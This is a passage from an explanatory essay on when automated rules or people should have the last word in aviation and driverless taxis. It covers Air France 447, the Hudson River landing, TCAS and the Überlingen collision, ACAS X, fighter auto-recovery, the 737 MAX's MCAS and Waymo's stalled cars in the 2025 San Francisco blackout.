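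Pilots, then, usually coped with the loss of speed readings without following the rule. But flight 447 had been flying steadily with its nose 2.5 degrees up, and leaving the nose and engines roughly as they were would have kept it flying. The rule's makers had foreseen the fault and written down a simple response that would have worked. As with the driverless car and the empty bag, the right rule went unused because nobody recognised the situation.

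The stall warning had the opposite flaw, because its makers had not planned for the situation. It ignored the angle of attack below 60 knots. That makes sense on the ground, where the vane that measures the angle may point anywhere, but the rule had no exception for an airliner falling through 35,000 feet.

### US Airways 1549

US Airways flight 1549, an Airbus A320 with 155 people on board, took off from LaGuardia airport in New York on the afternoon of 15 January 2009. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), the report by the NTSB, the American transport accident investigators, records that the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, said "birds" at 3:27:10. The first officer was flying, and the aircraft was about 2,800 feet up. A second later the cockpit recorder picked up thumps, and both engines began to slow down.

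Each engine had taken in at least two Canada geese, each weighing about eight pounds (3.6 kg). One goose went into the core of each engine, where the fuel burns. The heaviest birds the makers had fired into the core in certification tests weighed 2.5 pounds. Bird strikes rarely damaged two engines at once. Between 1990 and 2008, they damaged a single engine on 3,239 turbine-powered civil aircraft and two engines on 108.

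Sullenberger took the controls 12 seconds after the birds hit. Less than a minute after the strike, he told the air traffic controller that they might end up in the Hudson River. The controller offered him runways at LaGuardia and then, when he asked, one at Teterboro in New Jersey. He first accepted Teterboro, then said they could not reach it. The aircraft touched down on the river at 3:30:43, about three and a half minutes after the strike. Ferries were operating nearby, and the first reached the aircraft within about four minutes. Five people were seriously injured.

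### The river or a runway

Sullenberger told investigators that turning back to LaGuardia would have been an "irrevocable choice". If he had then found he could not reach the runway, he would have been low over a city with nowhere else to land. To choose a runway, he had to be sure he could reach it, line up with it, touch down gently enough not to start a fire, and stop on it. He thought Teterboro was too far away. The river was long, wide and smooth, and he was confident he could land on it.

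In April 2009, investigators used a simulator at Airbus's training centre in Toulouse to test whether the flight could have reached a runway. Pilots flew the same climb and lost both engines at the same point. In 15 usable runs with an immediate turn, they landed eight times. Five of the seven attempts on LaGuardia's runway 13 succeeded, as did two of the six on runway 22 and one of the two at Teterboro. Another run towards runway 13 failed when investigators added a 35-second delay, to allow for the time a real crew needs to work out what has happened and choose what to do.

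A single delayed run is weak evidence, but the real flight supports the same conclusion. The aircraft peaked at about 3,060 feet, roughly 20 seconds after the strike. Forty seconds later it was down to 1,650 feet, although it had gained some speed by descending. Any turn back would have used up more height.

When the board met in May 2010, MPR News' *A final look at Flight 1549* (2010) reported that tests had shown Sullenberger could have made it back. Airbus had told the board that a return to runway 13 was technically feasible, but that the pilots had made the right decision. Sullenberger could have made it back only by turning at once, before he knew that neither engine would recover. Even when pilots in the tests did this, knowing what was coming, seven of the 15 attempts failed. A fixed rule to turn back immediately would have had close to even odds of success, and failure would have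 meant a crash in a built-up area. A machine that recognised the damage at once might have done better, but none in 2009 could tell a crew how badly an engine was damaged.

### Out of order on the checklist

After taking control, Sullenberger called for the checklist for the failure of both engines, which had three parts and ran to three pages. Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where airliners spend most of their time, and had never considered writing one for low altitude. It concentrated on restarting the engines, ideally at 300 knots, but Flight 1549 never exceeded 214 knots after the bird strike. The instructions for landing on water were in the third part, which the crew had no time to start.

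Working from memory, the captain had already switched on the engine ignition, which was the first step on the list, and started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that generates electricity. Starting the unit was the eleventh of 15 steps in the first part, and the crew got only as far as the ninth. The NTSB judged that starting it early was critical because it kept the electrical supply going and the flight computers in normal law, the mode that includes stall protection. If the crew had followed the list in order, the aircraft would have lost that protection before it reached the river.

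The list also used up time. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines, but the fuel in them had never stopped burning. The damage was mechanical, which nothing in the cockpit showed. Still, the NTSB found that the crew were right to use the list, which was the closest match they had. Sullenberger used his discretion to do a later step first, which he could do because the first officer was working through the rest. The first officer had only 37 hours on the A320, but he had finished his training two weeks earlier and knew where to find the right page.

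### The last 150 feet

Sullenberger believed he was keeping to a safe speed on the way down, but the aircraft was at or slightly below the lowest recommended speed for most of the descent, and 15 to 19 knots below it in the last 200 feet. The NTSB attributed this partly to workload and stress, which narrowed his attention. The A320 has a spoken low-speed warning, but the computers suppress it during alerts from the system that warns of nearby ground, and that system gave 15 alerts in the last minute and a half.

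From 150 feet down to the water, the computers were preventing a stall. In the last 50 feet Sullenberger pulled the sidestick all the way back to raise the nose and soften the landing. The computers reduced the effect of his commands, so the angle of attack stayed at 13 to 14 degrees, below the limit of 17.5. The aircraft hit the river at 125 knots, sinking at 12.5 feet a second on a path 3.4 degrees below horizontal. Airbus's certification had assumed about half a degree. The impact broke open the rear fuselage and made the rear slide-rafts unusable.

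Stall protection both helped and hindered Sullenberger's landing. The NTSB found that it let him pull back fully without any risk of stalling, and that the aircraft gave the best performance available at that speed and weight. This protected him from the mistake that destroyed flight 447. The NTSB also found that the aircraft's reduced response made it harder to level off, and that Airbus did not teach pilots about this feature. When test crews tried landing on the river in a simulator, 11 of 12 runs ended with descent angles between 1.5 and 3.6 degrees. Only an Airbus test pilot, using a special technique, did better than the certification figure. Sullenberger's touchdown was within the range of pilots who had rehearsed it, though near the steep end.

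### How the two emergencies differed

| | Air France 447 | US Airways 1549 |
|---|---|---|
| What failed | Speed readings, for about a minute | Both engines, for good |
| How it appeared | Alarms and conflicting readings, in cloud at night | Birds ahead, thumps and falling engine noise, in clear daylight |
| Information the crew lacked | Which readings to trust, and the angle of attack | Whether the engines could restart |
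| Stall protection | Lost at the start | Working until touchdown |
| Written procedure | Suited the fault, but nobody called for it | Written for high altitude, and the crew used part of it |
| Pilot flying after the failure | The least experienced of three, with 2,936 hours | The captain, with 19,663 hours |
| Time to impact | 4 minutes 23 seconds | About 3 minutes 30 seconds |

The US Airways crew knew within seconds what had gone wrong and what it meant. Their flight instruments worked, so they could concentrate on where to land. Before the Air France crew could decide what to do, they had to work out what was wrong from instruments that had just given false readings. By the time the airspeed readings were correct again, the pilots had begun to lose confidence in them.

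Too many things differed between the two flights to tell how much each one mattered. The crews' experience is another possible explanation, but the more experienced co-pilot on flight 447 had 4,479 hours on that type of aircraft and did not identify the stall, nor did the captain in nearly three minutes back in the cockpit.

The automation's behaviour on the two flights is probably the most useful comparison for deciding when people should take over. On flight 1549 it kept doing the one job that an overloaded pilot was likely to get wrong. On flight 447 it handed over flying, thrust and stall protection together, when the crew knew least. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, and this autopilot did sound an alarm, but the alarm made only the disconnection obvious. A warning that the speeds were unreliable, with an instruction to hold the nose and thrust steady, would have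 helped more.

### Training and equipment since 2009

According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, Airbus and Air France had already recognised the weakness of the probes, and modifications began on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash. The European regulator, now the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), had reviewed earlier cases of icing and decided not to require the change, but it made the change compulsory within three months of the crash.

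The BEA made 41 recommendations. Flying's *the final chapter* highlights better initial and recurrent training, clearer indications on the flight instruments and a review of how stall warnings behave at very low speeds. Pilot training changed most visibly. Before 2009 airline pilots practised the approach to a stall but seldom the stall itself, and examiners wanted them to lose as little height as possible. That encouraged pilots to apply full thrust and hold the nose up, much as the co-pilot did on flight 447. In February 2009 the captain of a Colgan Air turboprop near Buffalo, New York, also pulled back on the controls when his stall warning went off, and 50 people died.

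The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued new guidance on stalls in 2012 that made lowering the nose the first priority, even if the aircraft lost height. In 2013 it required airlines to train pilots in full stalls and in recovering from upsets (unintended departures from normal attitudes or speeds), and gave them until 2019 to comply. Many simulators could not realistically reproduce how an aircraft behaves beyond the stall, so they needed better models. In Europe, since December 2019, new commercial pilots heading for airline work have also spent at least three hours practising upsets in a real aeroplane.

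Airliners rarely stall, so it is hard to tell whether these changes have prevented crashes. Pilots' skills also fade without everyday practice at the controls, which short courses don't provide. Since 2013, the FAA has urged airlines to let crews fly by hand more often in suitable conditions.

After investigating flight 1549, the NTSB recommended a checklist for losing both engines at low altitude, simulator practice for that case, and training on how the computers can reduce a pilot's commands near the stall. It also recommended guidelines for emergency checklists in general, including points where a crew could skip ahead. A line such as "below 3,000 feet, go to the landing steps" would have taken the US Airways crew past the restart attempts. The written procedure would then include what Sullenberger improvised, at least for crews who lose both engines near the ground.

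Regulators found that the A330's autopilot could become available again while the speed readings were still wrong, if two faulty probes agreed. They first told crews not to switch it back on, then required software that prevented them from doing so. When the probes fail, Airbus's A350, which entered service in 2015, automatically displays a backup speed calculated from the angle of attack and other data. A crew in flight 447's position would still have to take over, but they would have a usable speed reading.

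### One pilot in the cruise

Long flights carry three or four pilots so that two are always on duty in the cockpit. Aircraft makers have proposed carrying only two, who would fly together for take-off and landing and take turns resting while cruising. Regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations. In 2021 Reuters reported that Cathay Pacific and Airbus were preparing such a scheme for the A350 and hoped to introduce it in 2025.

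Supporters can point out that the second co-pilot on flight 447 did not prevent the crash, and that an aircraft that could keep itself level and out of a stall after any likely failure would need one fewer pilot than one that immediately hands over control. Landing without a pilot is also becoming possible. In 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland, which can land certain small aircraft if the pilot collapses.

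The best evidence on present-day airliners comes from a simulator study that NASA and the FAA reported in 2017. Airline pilots handled system failures either in pairs or with fewer people at the controls. Pilots flying alone had a significantly higher workload and rated safety and their own performance lower, but every crew overcame the failures, so the result does not fully support either side. The volunteers were awake and expected something to go wrong, and the ratings do not show how often tired pilots on ordinary flights would have coped.

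In research EASA published in 2025, researchers concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate, with current cockpit designs, that one pilot in the cruise would be as safe as two. Their concerns included a pilot falling ill or asleep, mistakes with no colleague to catch them, toilet breaks, and sleep inertia (grogginess after waking). Until cockpits change, the proposal has no clear route to approval in Europe. American rules still require at least two pilots on airline flights.

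A resting pilot may not return in time to help in an emergency. The captain of flight 447 had been out of the cockpit for less than ten minutes when his colleague began calling him. He came back 52 seconds later, when the aircraft was already falling at 10,000 feet a minute. A pilot woken after two hours' sleep would probably take longer, and until then a pilot flying alone would have nobody to point out that the aircraft was climbing.

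## Collision-avoidance systems that outrank the pilot

The two Airbus crews of 2009 had about four minutes to respond to their emergencies. Pilots on course to hit another aircraft have less than a minute, and a fighter pilot diving towards the ground may have only a few seconds. In these two shorter emergencies, aviation authorities have given a rule precedence over the pilot, which is the opposite of what one would conclude from the comparison with driving.

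### How TCAS works

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS, protects airliners when flight planning and air traffic control have both failed to keep them apart. Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trace the American requirement for TCAS to two mid-air collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. TCAS sends a radio signal up to once a second, and the transponders on nearby aircraft reply with their identity and altitude. TCAS calculates distance from the delay before each reply, and closing speed from the change in distance between replies. It then divides distance by closing speed to estimate the time until the two aircraft are closest.

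The pilots first get a traffic alert, which prompts them to look for the other aircraft. FAA slides give its threshold as 20 to 48 seconds before the closest approach, with longer times at higher altitudes. A *resolution advisory*, an instruction to climb, descend or level off, follows at 15 to 35 seconds. Both also depend on how close the aircraft are in height. Time alone would be a poor test when one aircraft is slowly overtaking another. At a distance of one kilometre and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the estimated time to closest approach is 100 seconds, but a slight turn could bring them together much sooner. TCAS therefore also applies a minimum distance, which for traffic alerts is 0.3 to 1.3 nautical miles (0.6 to 2.4 km).

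Suppose two airliners are flying head-on at 36,000 feet, each at 240 m/s (about 470 knots). They close at 480 m/s, so the traffic alert comes when they are 23 km apart and the instruction at about 17 km. At 17 km an airliner's wingspan looks about a quarter as wide as the full moon, and a pilot could easily miss it. TCAS allows the pilots five seconds to respond, which leaves 30 seconds before they meet. An aircraft that settles into a climb or descent of 1,500 feet a minute moves about 700 feet in that time. The two pass 1,400 feet apart if one climbs and the other descends, and 700 feet apart if only one responds, but they are still at the same height if both descend.

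The two TCAS units must therefore choose opposite directions. Each transponder has a permanent address, and the unit with the lower address chooses first. It calculates where a standard climb and a standard descent would leave the aircraft, picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, and then the gentlest instruction that gives enough. It sends the other unit a message, "do not climb" or "do not descend", which that unit must obey. Katz and colleagues cite simulations in which TCAS cut collision risk about eightfold if one aircraft had it, and about 62-fold if both had it and both crews responded.

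In most airliners, TCAS detects the threat and selects the manoeuvre, but the pilots fly it and can get it wrong. AVweb's *Safety is Built In, Not Assumed*, an article arguing for better cockpit displays of nearby traffic, mentions a study in which nearly half of pilots responded weakly or incorrectly. It also describes two passenger aircraft that came within seconds of colliding over Atlanta's main airport in the summer of 2026, before TCAS intervened. Airbus has developed an autopilot mode that flies the manoeuvre automatically.

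### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

A Boeing 757 carrying freight from Bergamo to Brussels and a Tupolev Tu-154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona approached each other at right angles over southern Germany on a clear night, both at 36,000 feet. They collided, killing all 71 people on board. The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* lists two pilots in the Boeing, and 60 passengers and nine crew in the Tupolev.

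A controller in Zürich, employed by the Swiss company Skyguide, was responsible for both aircraft. His colleague was resting, and he was also using a second screen to guide a late arrival at another airport. Maintenance work had disabled the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his radar display. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger and repeatedly tried to ring him but could not get through. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute.

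| Seconds before collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic alert |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS instructs the Boeing to descend faster |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew report by radio that they are in a TCAS descent |
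| 8 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's crew noticed the contradiction. In the BFU transcript, one pilot remarks, "It says 'climb'", and another replies, "He is guiding us down." They kept descending. Their operating manual described obeying the controller as the most important protection against collision and TCAS as an additional aid, so they were following a rule too. The Boeing crew's manuals gave TCAS priority.

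Either plan would probably have worked by itself. The aircraft collided 1,110 feet below their starting height. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, the Tupolev would have passed more than 1,000 feet beneath it. If the Tupolev had climbed, the Boeing would have passed beneath it with even more room. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions on his screen, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs only 13 seconds before the collision. He was busy with the other arrival and did not take it in.

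The danger was already known from a January 2001 incident in which one Japan Airlines crew followed TCAS and another followed a controller who had mixed up their flight numbers. Both aircraft descended, and one captain avoided a collision by eye with a manoeuvre that contributed to about 100 injuries. International rules at the time did not make clear whether TCAS or the controller took priority. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reported that the BFU blamed these ambiguities for differences between countries and manufacturers, though the agency criticised Skyguide most heavily.

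In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets international aviation rules, required pilots to follow a resolution advisory even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must stop giving that aircraft instructions until the conflict is over. Putting either TCAS or the controller first would have removed the contradiction. ICAO chose TCAS, which issues an instruction only when the controller's plan has already failed and can coordinate both aircraft in less time than a controller needs to speak to one. Pilots may still refuse an advisory if following it would endanger the aircraft, and warnings of a stall or of nearby ground rank above TCAS.

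Engineers also changed the software. The version in use in 2002 could reverse its instructions if one crew disobeyed, but *TCAS II version 7.1* describes cases in which it failed to do so because the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other vertically. Version 7.1, now compulsory in Europe, corrects this. It also replaces the instruction "adjust vertical speed, adjust" with "level off, level off". Some pilots had responded to the old instruction by climbing or descending faster.

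TCAS still leaves some cases to people. It gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet, where a descent could be fatal and aircraft often pass close to each other on purpose. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided at about 300 feet near Reagan National airport in Washington, killing 67 people. TCAS had given the jet's crew a traffic alert about 20 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory.

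### ACAS X

The rules in TCAS are handwritten "if–then" statements that project each aircraft's path as a straight line. Katz and colleagues explain that changing one can affect collisions and false alarms in ways that are hard to predict. Needless alerts increased as traffic grew. For TCAS's successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), engineers specified what they wanted to avoid and had a computer work out the best instruction for each situation.

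The *state* of an encounter consists of the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the previous instruction and the time left until the aircraft are horizontally too close. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from one state to another. In the model, the other aircraft accelerates up or down at random, and a pilot who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding each second. Engineers used nine months of radar tracks covering much of the United States to build the models for testing the system.

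A collision carries a very large penalty, while an alert, a stronger instruction or a reversal each carries a small one. The computer works backwards from the moment of closest approach, and gives each instruction *a* in each state *s* a value:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) · max Q(s′, a′)

R is the penalty, written as a negative number, and P is the probability of arriving in the next state s′. The sum runs over all possible next states, and the maximum is over the instructions *a′* available there. Suppose the penalty is 1,000,000 points for a collision and 100 for an alert. If alerting now rather than a second later would cut the chance of a collision by one in 20,000, it would reduce the expected collision penalty by 50 points, so it is better to wait. If it would cut the chance by one in 5,000, the reduction would be 200 points, so the alert should sound.

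The aircraft carries the finished table. Because its sensors are imprecise, the software considers several possible states, weights their values by likelihood, and chooses the instruction with the best average. When the other aircraft is level and at nearly the same height, the best choice can be to wait until it is clearer which aircraft will end up higher.

ACAS X depends less than TCAS on everyone obeying, because its model already includes pilots who respond late and aircraft that move unexpectedly. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that in simulated encounters ACAS X was safer than TCAS, alerted less often and reversed fewer instructions. RTCA, an American standards body, accepted it in September 2018 as the next standard. Airline pilots will receive the same kinds of instruction as before, and ACAS X coordinates with older TCAS units in the same way. People still exercise judgement,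 but years in advance, when they decide how many needless alerts to accept for each collision avoided.

### Automatic recovery in fighters

TCAS needs a conscious pilot, but a fighter pilot can black out in a tight turn because the acceleration drains blood from the brain. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) puts the average loss of consciousness at 12 seconds, with another 15 seconds to recover. Pilots can also lose track of which way is up or concentrate too hard on a target. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounted for 75 per cent of pilot deaths in the F-16.

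The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. On the F-16, it waits until almost the last moment when recovery is possible, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Like automatic emergency braking, it acts late by design. Fighter pilots fly low on purpose, and intervening earlier would interrupt normal flying and tempt them to switch the system off. Pilots can override the recovery, but it works even if they are unconscious. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, records 1,670 automatic recoveries in tests up to 2010 without a failure.

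Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* describes how an F-22 pilot lost sight of his opponent over the Pacific during a practice dogfight in March 2021. The aircraft was 4,520 feet above the sea, pointing 42 degrees down at about 800 mph, when the system took over. At that speed and angle it was descending at nearly 800 feet a second and would have hit the water in less than six seconds. Its lowest altitude during the recovery was 1,730 feet.

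In 2022 the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, and The Aviationist was still giving that total in late 2025. Lockheed Martin counts 13 pilots in the 12 F-16s, and the F-22 has a single seat, so the total is 15 aircraft and 16 pilots. Counting rescues always involves guessing what the pilot would have done, and the F-22 cases are disputed. In one, in 2016, the software only sounded a warning and the pilot recovered by himself. The Air Force counted all three because it judged that the pilots would otherwise probably have been lost or flown dangerously low, while Lockheed Martin accepted only one, from Alaska in 2020.

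The US Navy's Super Hornets have so far had a system that only warns the pilot. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will install automatic recovery in them.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX also had an automatic function that could move the aircraft's nose without a command from the pilots. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat further forward, which made the nose tend to rise at high angles of attack. Boeing therefore added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It acted when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps up and the measured angle of attack was high. The aircraft had two vanes measuring that angle, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

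On 29 October 2018, the vane that MCAS was using on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the captain repeatedly corrected it. He then handed over to the first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, a vane failed on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 shortly after take-off. The crew switched off the motor that moves the tail, as Boeing had advised after the first crash, but by then the aircraft was flying too fast for them to turn the tail back with the hand wheel. They restored power to the motor, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing 157 people.

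Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual before the first crash, and had assumed that a crew would recognise the fault as a familiar problem with the tail motor and respond within about four seconds. In 2019 the NTSB found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had reproduced the nose movement but not the other alarms a faulty vane would set off. On both flights that crashed, those alarms included a stall warning and conflicting speeds, much as on Air France 447. Human intervention did work once, the evening before the Lion Air crash, when a different crew had the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the motor and reached Jakarta. They didn't record this in the maintenance log, and the aircraft flew again the next morning.

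Before the MAX returned to service, Boeing changed MCAS to compare both vanes and stay inactive if they disagreed by more than a few degrees. It now acts only once for each rise in the angle of attack, and the pilots can always overcome it with the control column. The FAA also required simulator training.

### When a rule can have the last word

TCAS only has to keep an aircraft away from other aircraft, and Auto GCAS only has to keep it from hitting the ground. These situations are easier to model because, as with automatic emergency braking, one short manoeuvre is nearly always the remedy. MCAS also had a narrow goal, but its makers modelled the aerodynamics much more carefully than the failure of an angle-of-attack vane.

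The systems that worked also used information independent of the person who had made the mistake. TCAS gets its distances from transponders rather than from the controller's radar, and Auto GCAS relies on navigation data when the pilot's inner ear misleads him. MCAS acted on a single reading, with no other to check it against. False alarms also did far less harm in the successful systems. A needless TCAS instruction usually moves an airliner a few hundred feet and a needless recovery spoils a fighter's manoeuvre, whereas MCAS could go on acting on a false reading until the aircraft was beyond control.

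The systems also differ in timing, because TCAS and Auto GCAS take decisions away from people when only seconds remain, while MCAS could act wrongly at any time when the pilots were flying by hand, leaving them a few seconds to work out why.

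## Driverless taxis in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

TCAS and Auto GCAS take over because there is no time to consult a person. A taxi in city traffic can usually stop and wait for advice, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has built its driverless service around that. Its cars drive themselves, but send a question to a member of staff when the software cannot determine with confidence how to proceed. On 20 December 2025 an outage cut power to traffic lights across a large part of San Francisco, and many cars sent the same question at about the same time.

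The cars already had a rule to treat a junction with dark signals as a four-way stop, where everyone halts and then goes in turn. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. At some of them, the software sent remote staff a request to confirm that it was safe to go, and the car waited for a reply. Waymo had introduced this check as a precaution when it had few cars on the road, and the check had worked in smaller outages.

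### What remote staff can and cannot do

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes remote assistants' answers as advice that the software may use or reject. The assistants do not steer or brake, and they do not watch any car continuously. A message typically takes 0.15 seconds to travel one way between a car and the American centres, and 0.25 seconds for centres abroad, which is quick enough for a stationary car. Particle News, summarising a letter from Waymo to Senator Ed Markey, reports that the car resolves most questions itself before a person responds.

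The California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's new regulations, distinguishes a remote assistant, who may give a car information, advice or a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers, brakes or accelerates it in real time. Waymo says it has never used remote driving. Its closest equivalent is a tool that some American staff could use to prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 mph (3 km/h). The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported in February that nobody had used it outside training. Tesla told the senator that its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 mph.

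Remote advice can also be wrong. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, notes that all of them expected their software to ignore dangerous advice. It also cites an NTSB investigation of a Waymo that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff help the cars.

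Waymo says it has about 70 remote operators on duty worldwide at any given time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports the same, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) gives 70 as the number employed. Filling one post around the clock takes at least four people on 40-hour weeks, so the number employed is probably nearer 300. Waymo gave the figure of 70 in February 2026, two months after the blackout, and it doesn't show how many people were working that evening.

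### The afternoon and evening of 20 December

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, according to Fortune (2025). The two fullest accounts of what followed are filings to the state's Public Utilities Commission. Waymo (2026) answers the commission's questions, and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the city's side, including that of its fire and emergency departments. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) adds text messages between the mayor and Waymo's co-chief executive.

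| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars have no notable trouble crossing them |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling some cars because its own premises have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise far above the usual number |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and meets a disabled Waymo on the way |
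| 5:32 pm | The city tells driverless-car companies to avoid the area of a fire, but a Waymo blocks a fire crew nearby |
| 5:46 pm | The mayor, Daniel Lurie, texts Waymo's co-chief executive about the blocked fire engine |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service and tries to park its cars or bring them in |
| 8:24 pm | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear |

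The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. City staff had first called Waymo's hotline for the emergency services about that car at 5:28 pm, and at 5:55 pm they were still asking when a crew would come. Between roughly 3 and 8 pm, emergency dispatchers called the hotline 31 times, for a total of two hours and 36 minutes. One dispatcher was on the phone for 53 minutes, mostly on hold.

At a hearing before city supervisors on 2 March 2026, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests from cars had also slowed its response to hotline calls, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. Yet the dispatchers' calls, including all the time on hold, would have kept a single phone line busy for only about half of those five hours, so a few people reserved for the hotline could have answered them. The weakness had already shown in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls, lasting 38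 minutes in all, and Waymo dealt with the problem only after a text from the mayor.

### Counting the stops

Waymo at first declined to tell the commission how many cars had stopped, citing trade secrets, as Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* reported. It released some figures in a filing three weeks later. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The second figure counts stops, about two per car, but KQED and SFCTA both reported it as more than 1,500 stalled cars.

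More than 96 per cent of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. In the rest, somebody had to fetch the car. Waymo told KQED that its own crews and tow trucks had retrieved 62 cars and that police, firefighters or other emergency workers had moved two, but city records show at least four incidents in which emergency workers moved a car.

Waymo warns against using the 1,593 stops to measure its effect on traffic, because some of the cars were waiting in an ordinary jam or behind another stationary vehicle. That is fair, but a two-minute stop also counts the same as a forty-minute one, and the company declined to say at the hearing how long its cars had blocked the road.

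SFMTA found 42 separate reports of trouble with driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of the incidents a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, in one case for 41 minutes. The city admits that its records are poor evidence because staff were too busy to write everything down. It also admits that most of the extra emergency calls that day were unrelated to driverless cars. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Cars without passengers still had to reach a depot or a parking space, often through the same dark junctions.

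### A queue with invented numbers

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that some experts at first suspected the blackout had cut the cars off from their remote staff. Waymo has since attributed the delays to the number of requests. It has not published how many there were or how long an answer takes, so the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose 800 cars are driving in the blacked-out area and each reaches a dark signal every two minutes of driving. Together they reach 400 signals a minute. Suppose available staff can answer 40 requests a minute. If the software requests confirmation at 5 per cent of signals, 20 requests arrive each minute and the cars hardly wait. At 10 per cent, 40 arrive and the staff have no time to spare, and above that a queue forms.

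The queue stops growing at some point, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Let M be the number of cars still moving and p the share of signals that prompt a request. The moving cars send M × p / 2 requests a minute, and the queue is steady when this equals 40:

M = 80 / p

If p is 50 per cent, M is 160, so 160 cars are moving and the other 640 are standing still. At 40 answers a minute, each stationary car waits about 16 minutes, then drives for four minutes on average before it needs another answer. If every car were moving at the start, about 400 would be waiting within four minutes.

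| Share of signals that prompt a request | Requests a minute if every car is moving | Cars waiting | Wait for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 | Almost none | Seconds |
| 10% | 40 | The limit | The limit |
| 20% | 80 | 400 | 10 minutes |
| 50% | 200 | 640 | 16 minutes |
| 100% | 400 | 720 | 18 minutes |

In the example, cars meet dark signals much more often than they did in reality. The real cars crossed an average of eight or nine each over the whole day, so either the staff were answering far fewer than 40 requests a minute or other kinds of request took up their time. Cars that blocked one another would have added to the delay. But any such system can handle only so many requests, and beyond that limit a modest rise leaves much of the fleet stopped.

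On an ordinary day the same staff would have plenty of time. If each of the 800 cars met something odd once an hour, such as a lorry unloading in the lane or an empty bag, they would send about 13 requests a minute. Because these events would be unrelated, the number would usually stay within about four of that average and practically never reach 40. Human staff can therefore serve a large fleet as long as the cars' problems are independent. When one cause makes every car send a request at once, the average no longer predicts the number of requests, and there are too few people to answer them.

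Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it was foreseeable. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that the blackout was "not an edge case", because California often loses power. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who works on automated driving, writes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that he and a colleague had already called for emergency plans that allow for overwhelmed remote assistants. Waymo's engineers had written a rule for a single dark signal, but they had not prepared the cars or the staff for hundreds at once.

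Each car recognised the dark signal in front of it, but people at Waymo had to recognise that the whole fleet had the same problem. Signals had been out since noon, and Waymo suspended its service about 55 minutes after the surge in requests. Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies driverless car safety, told Fortune that he saw a failure of operational management rather than of software.

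### How human drivers fared

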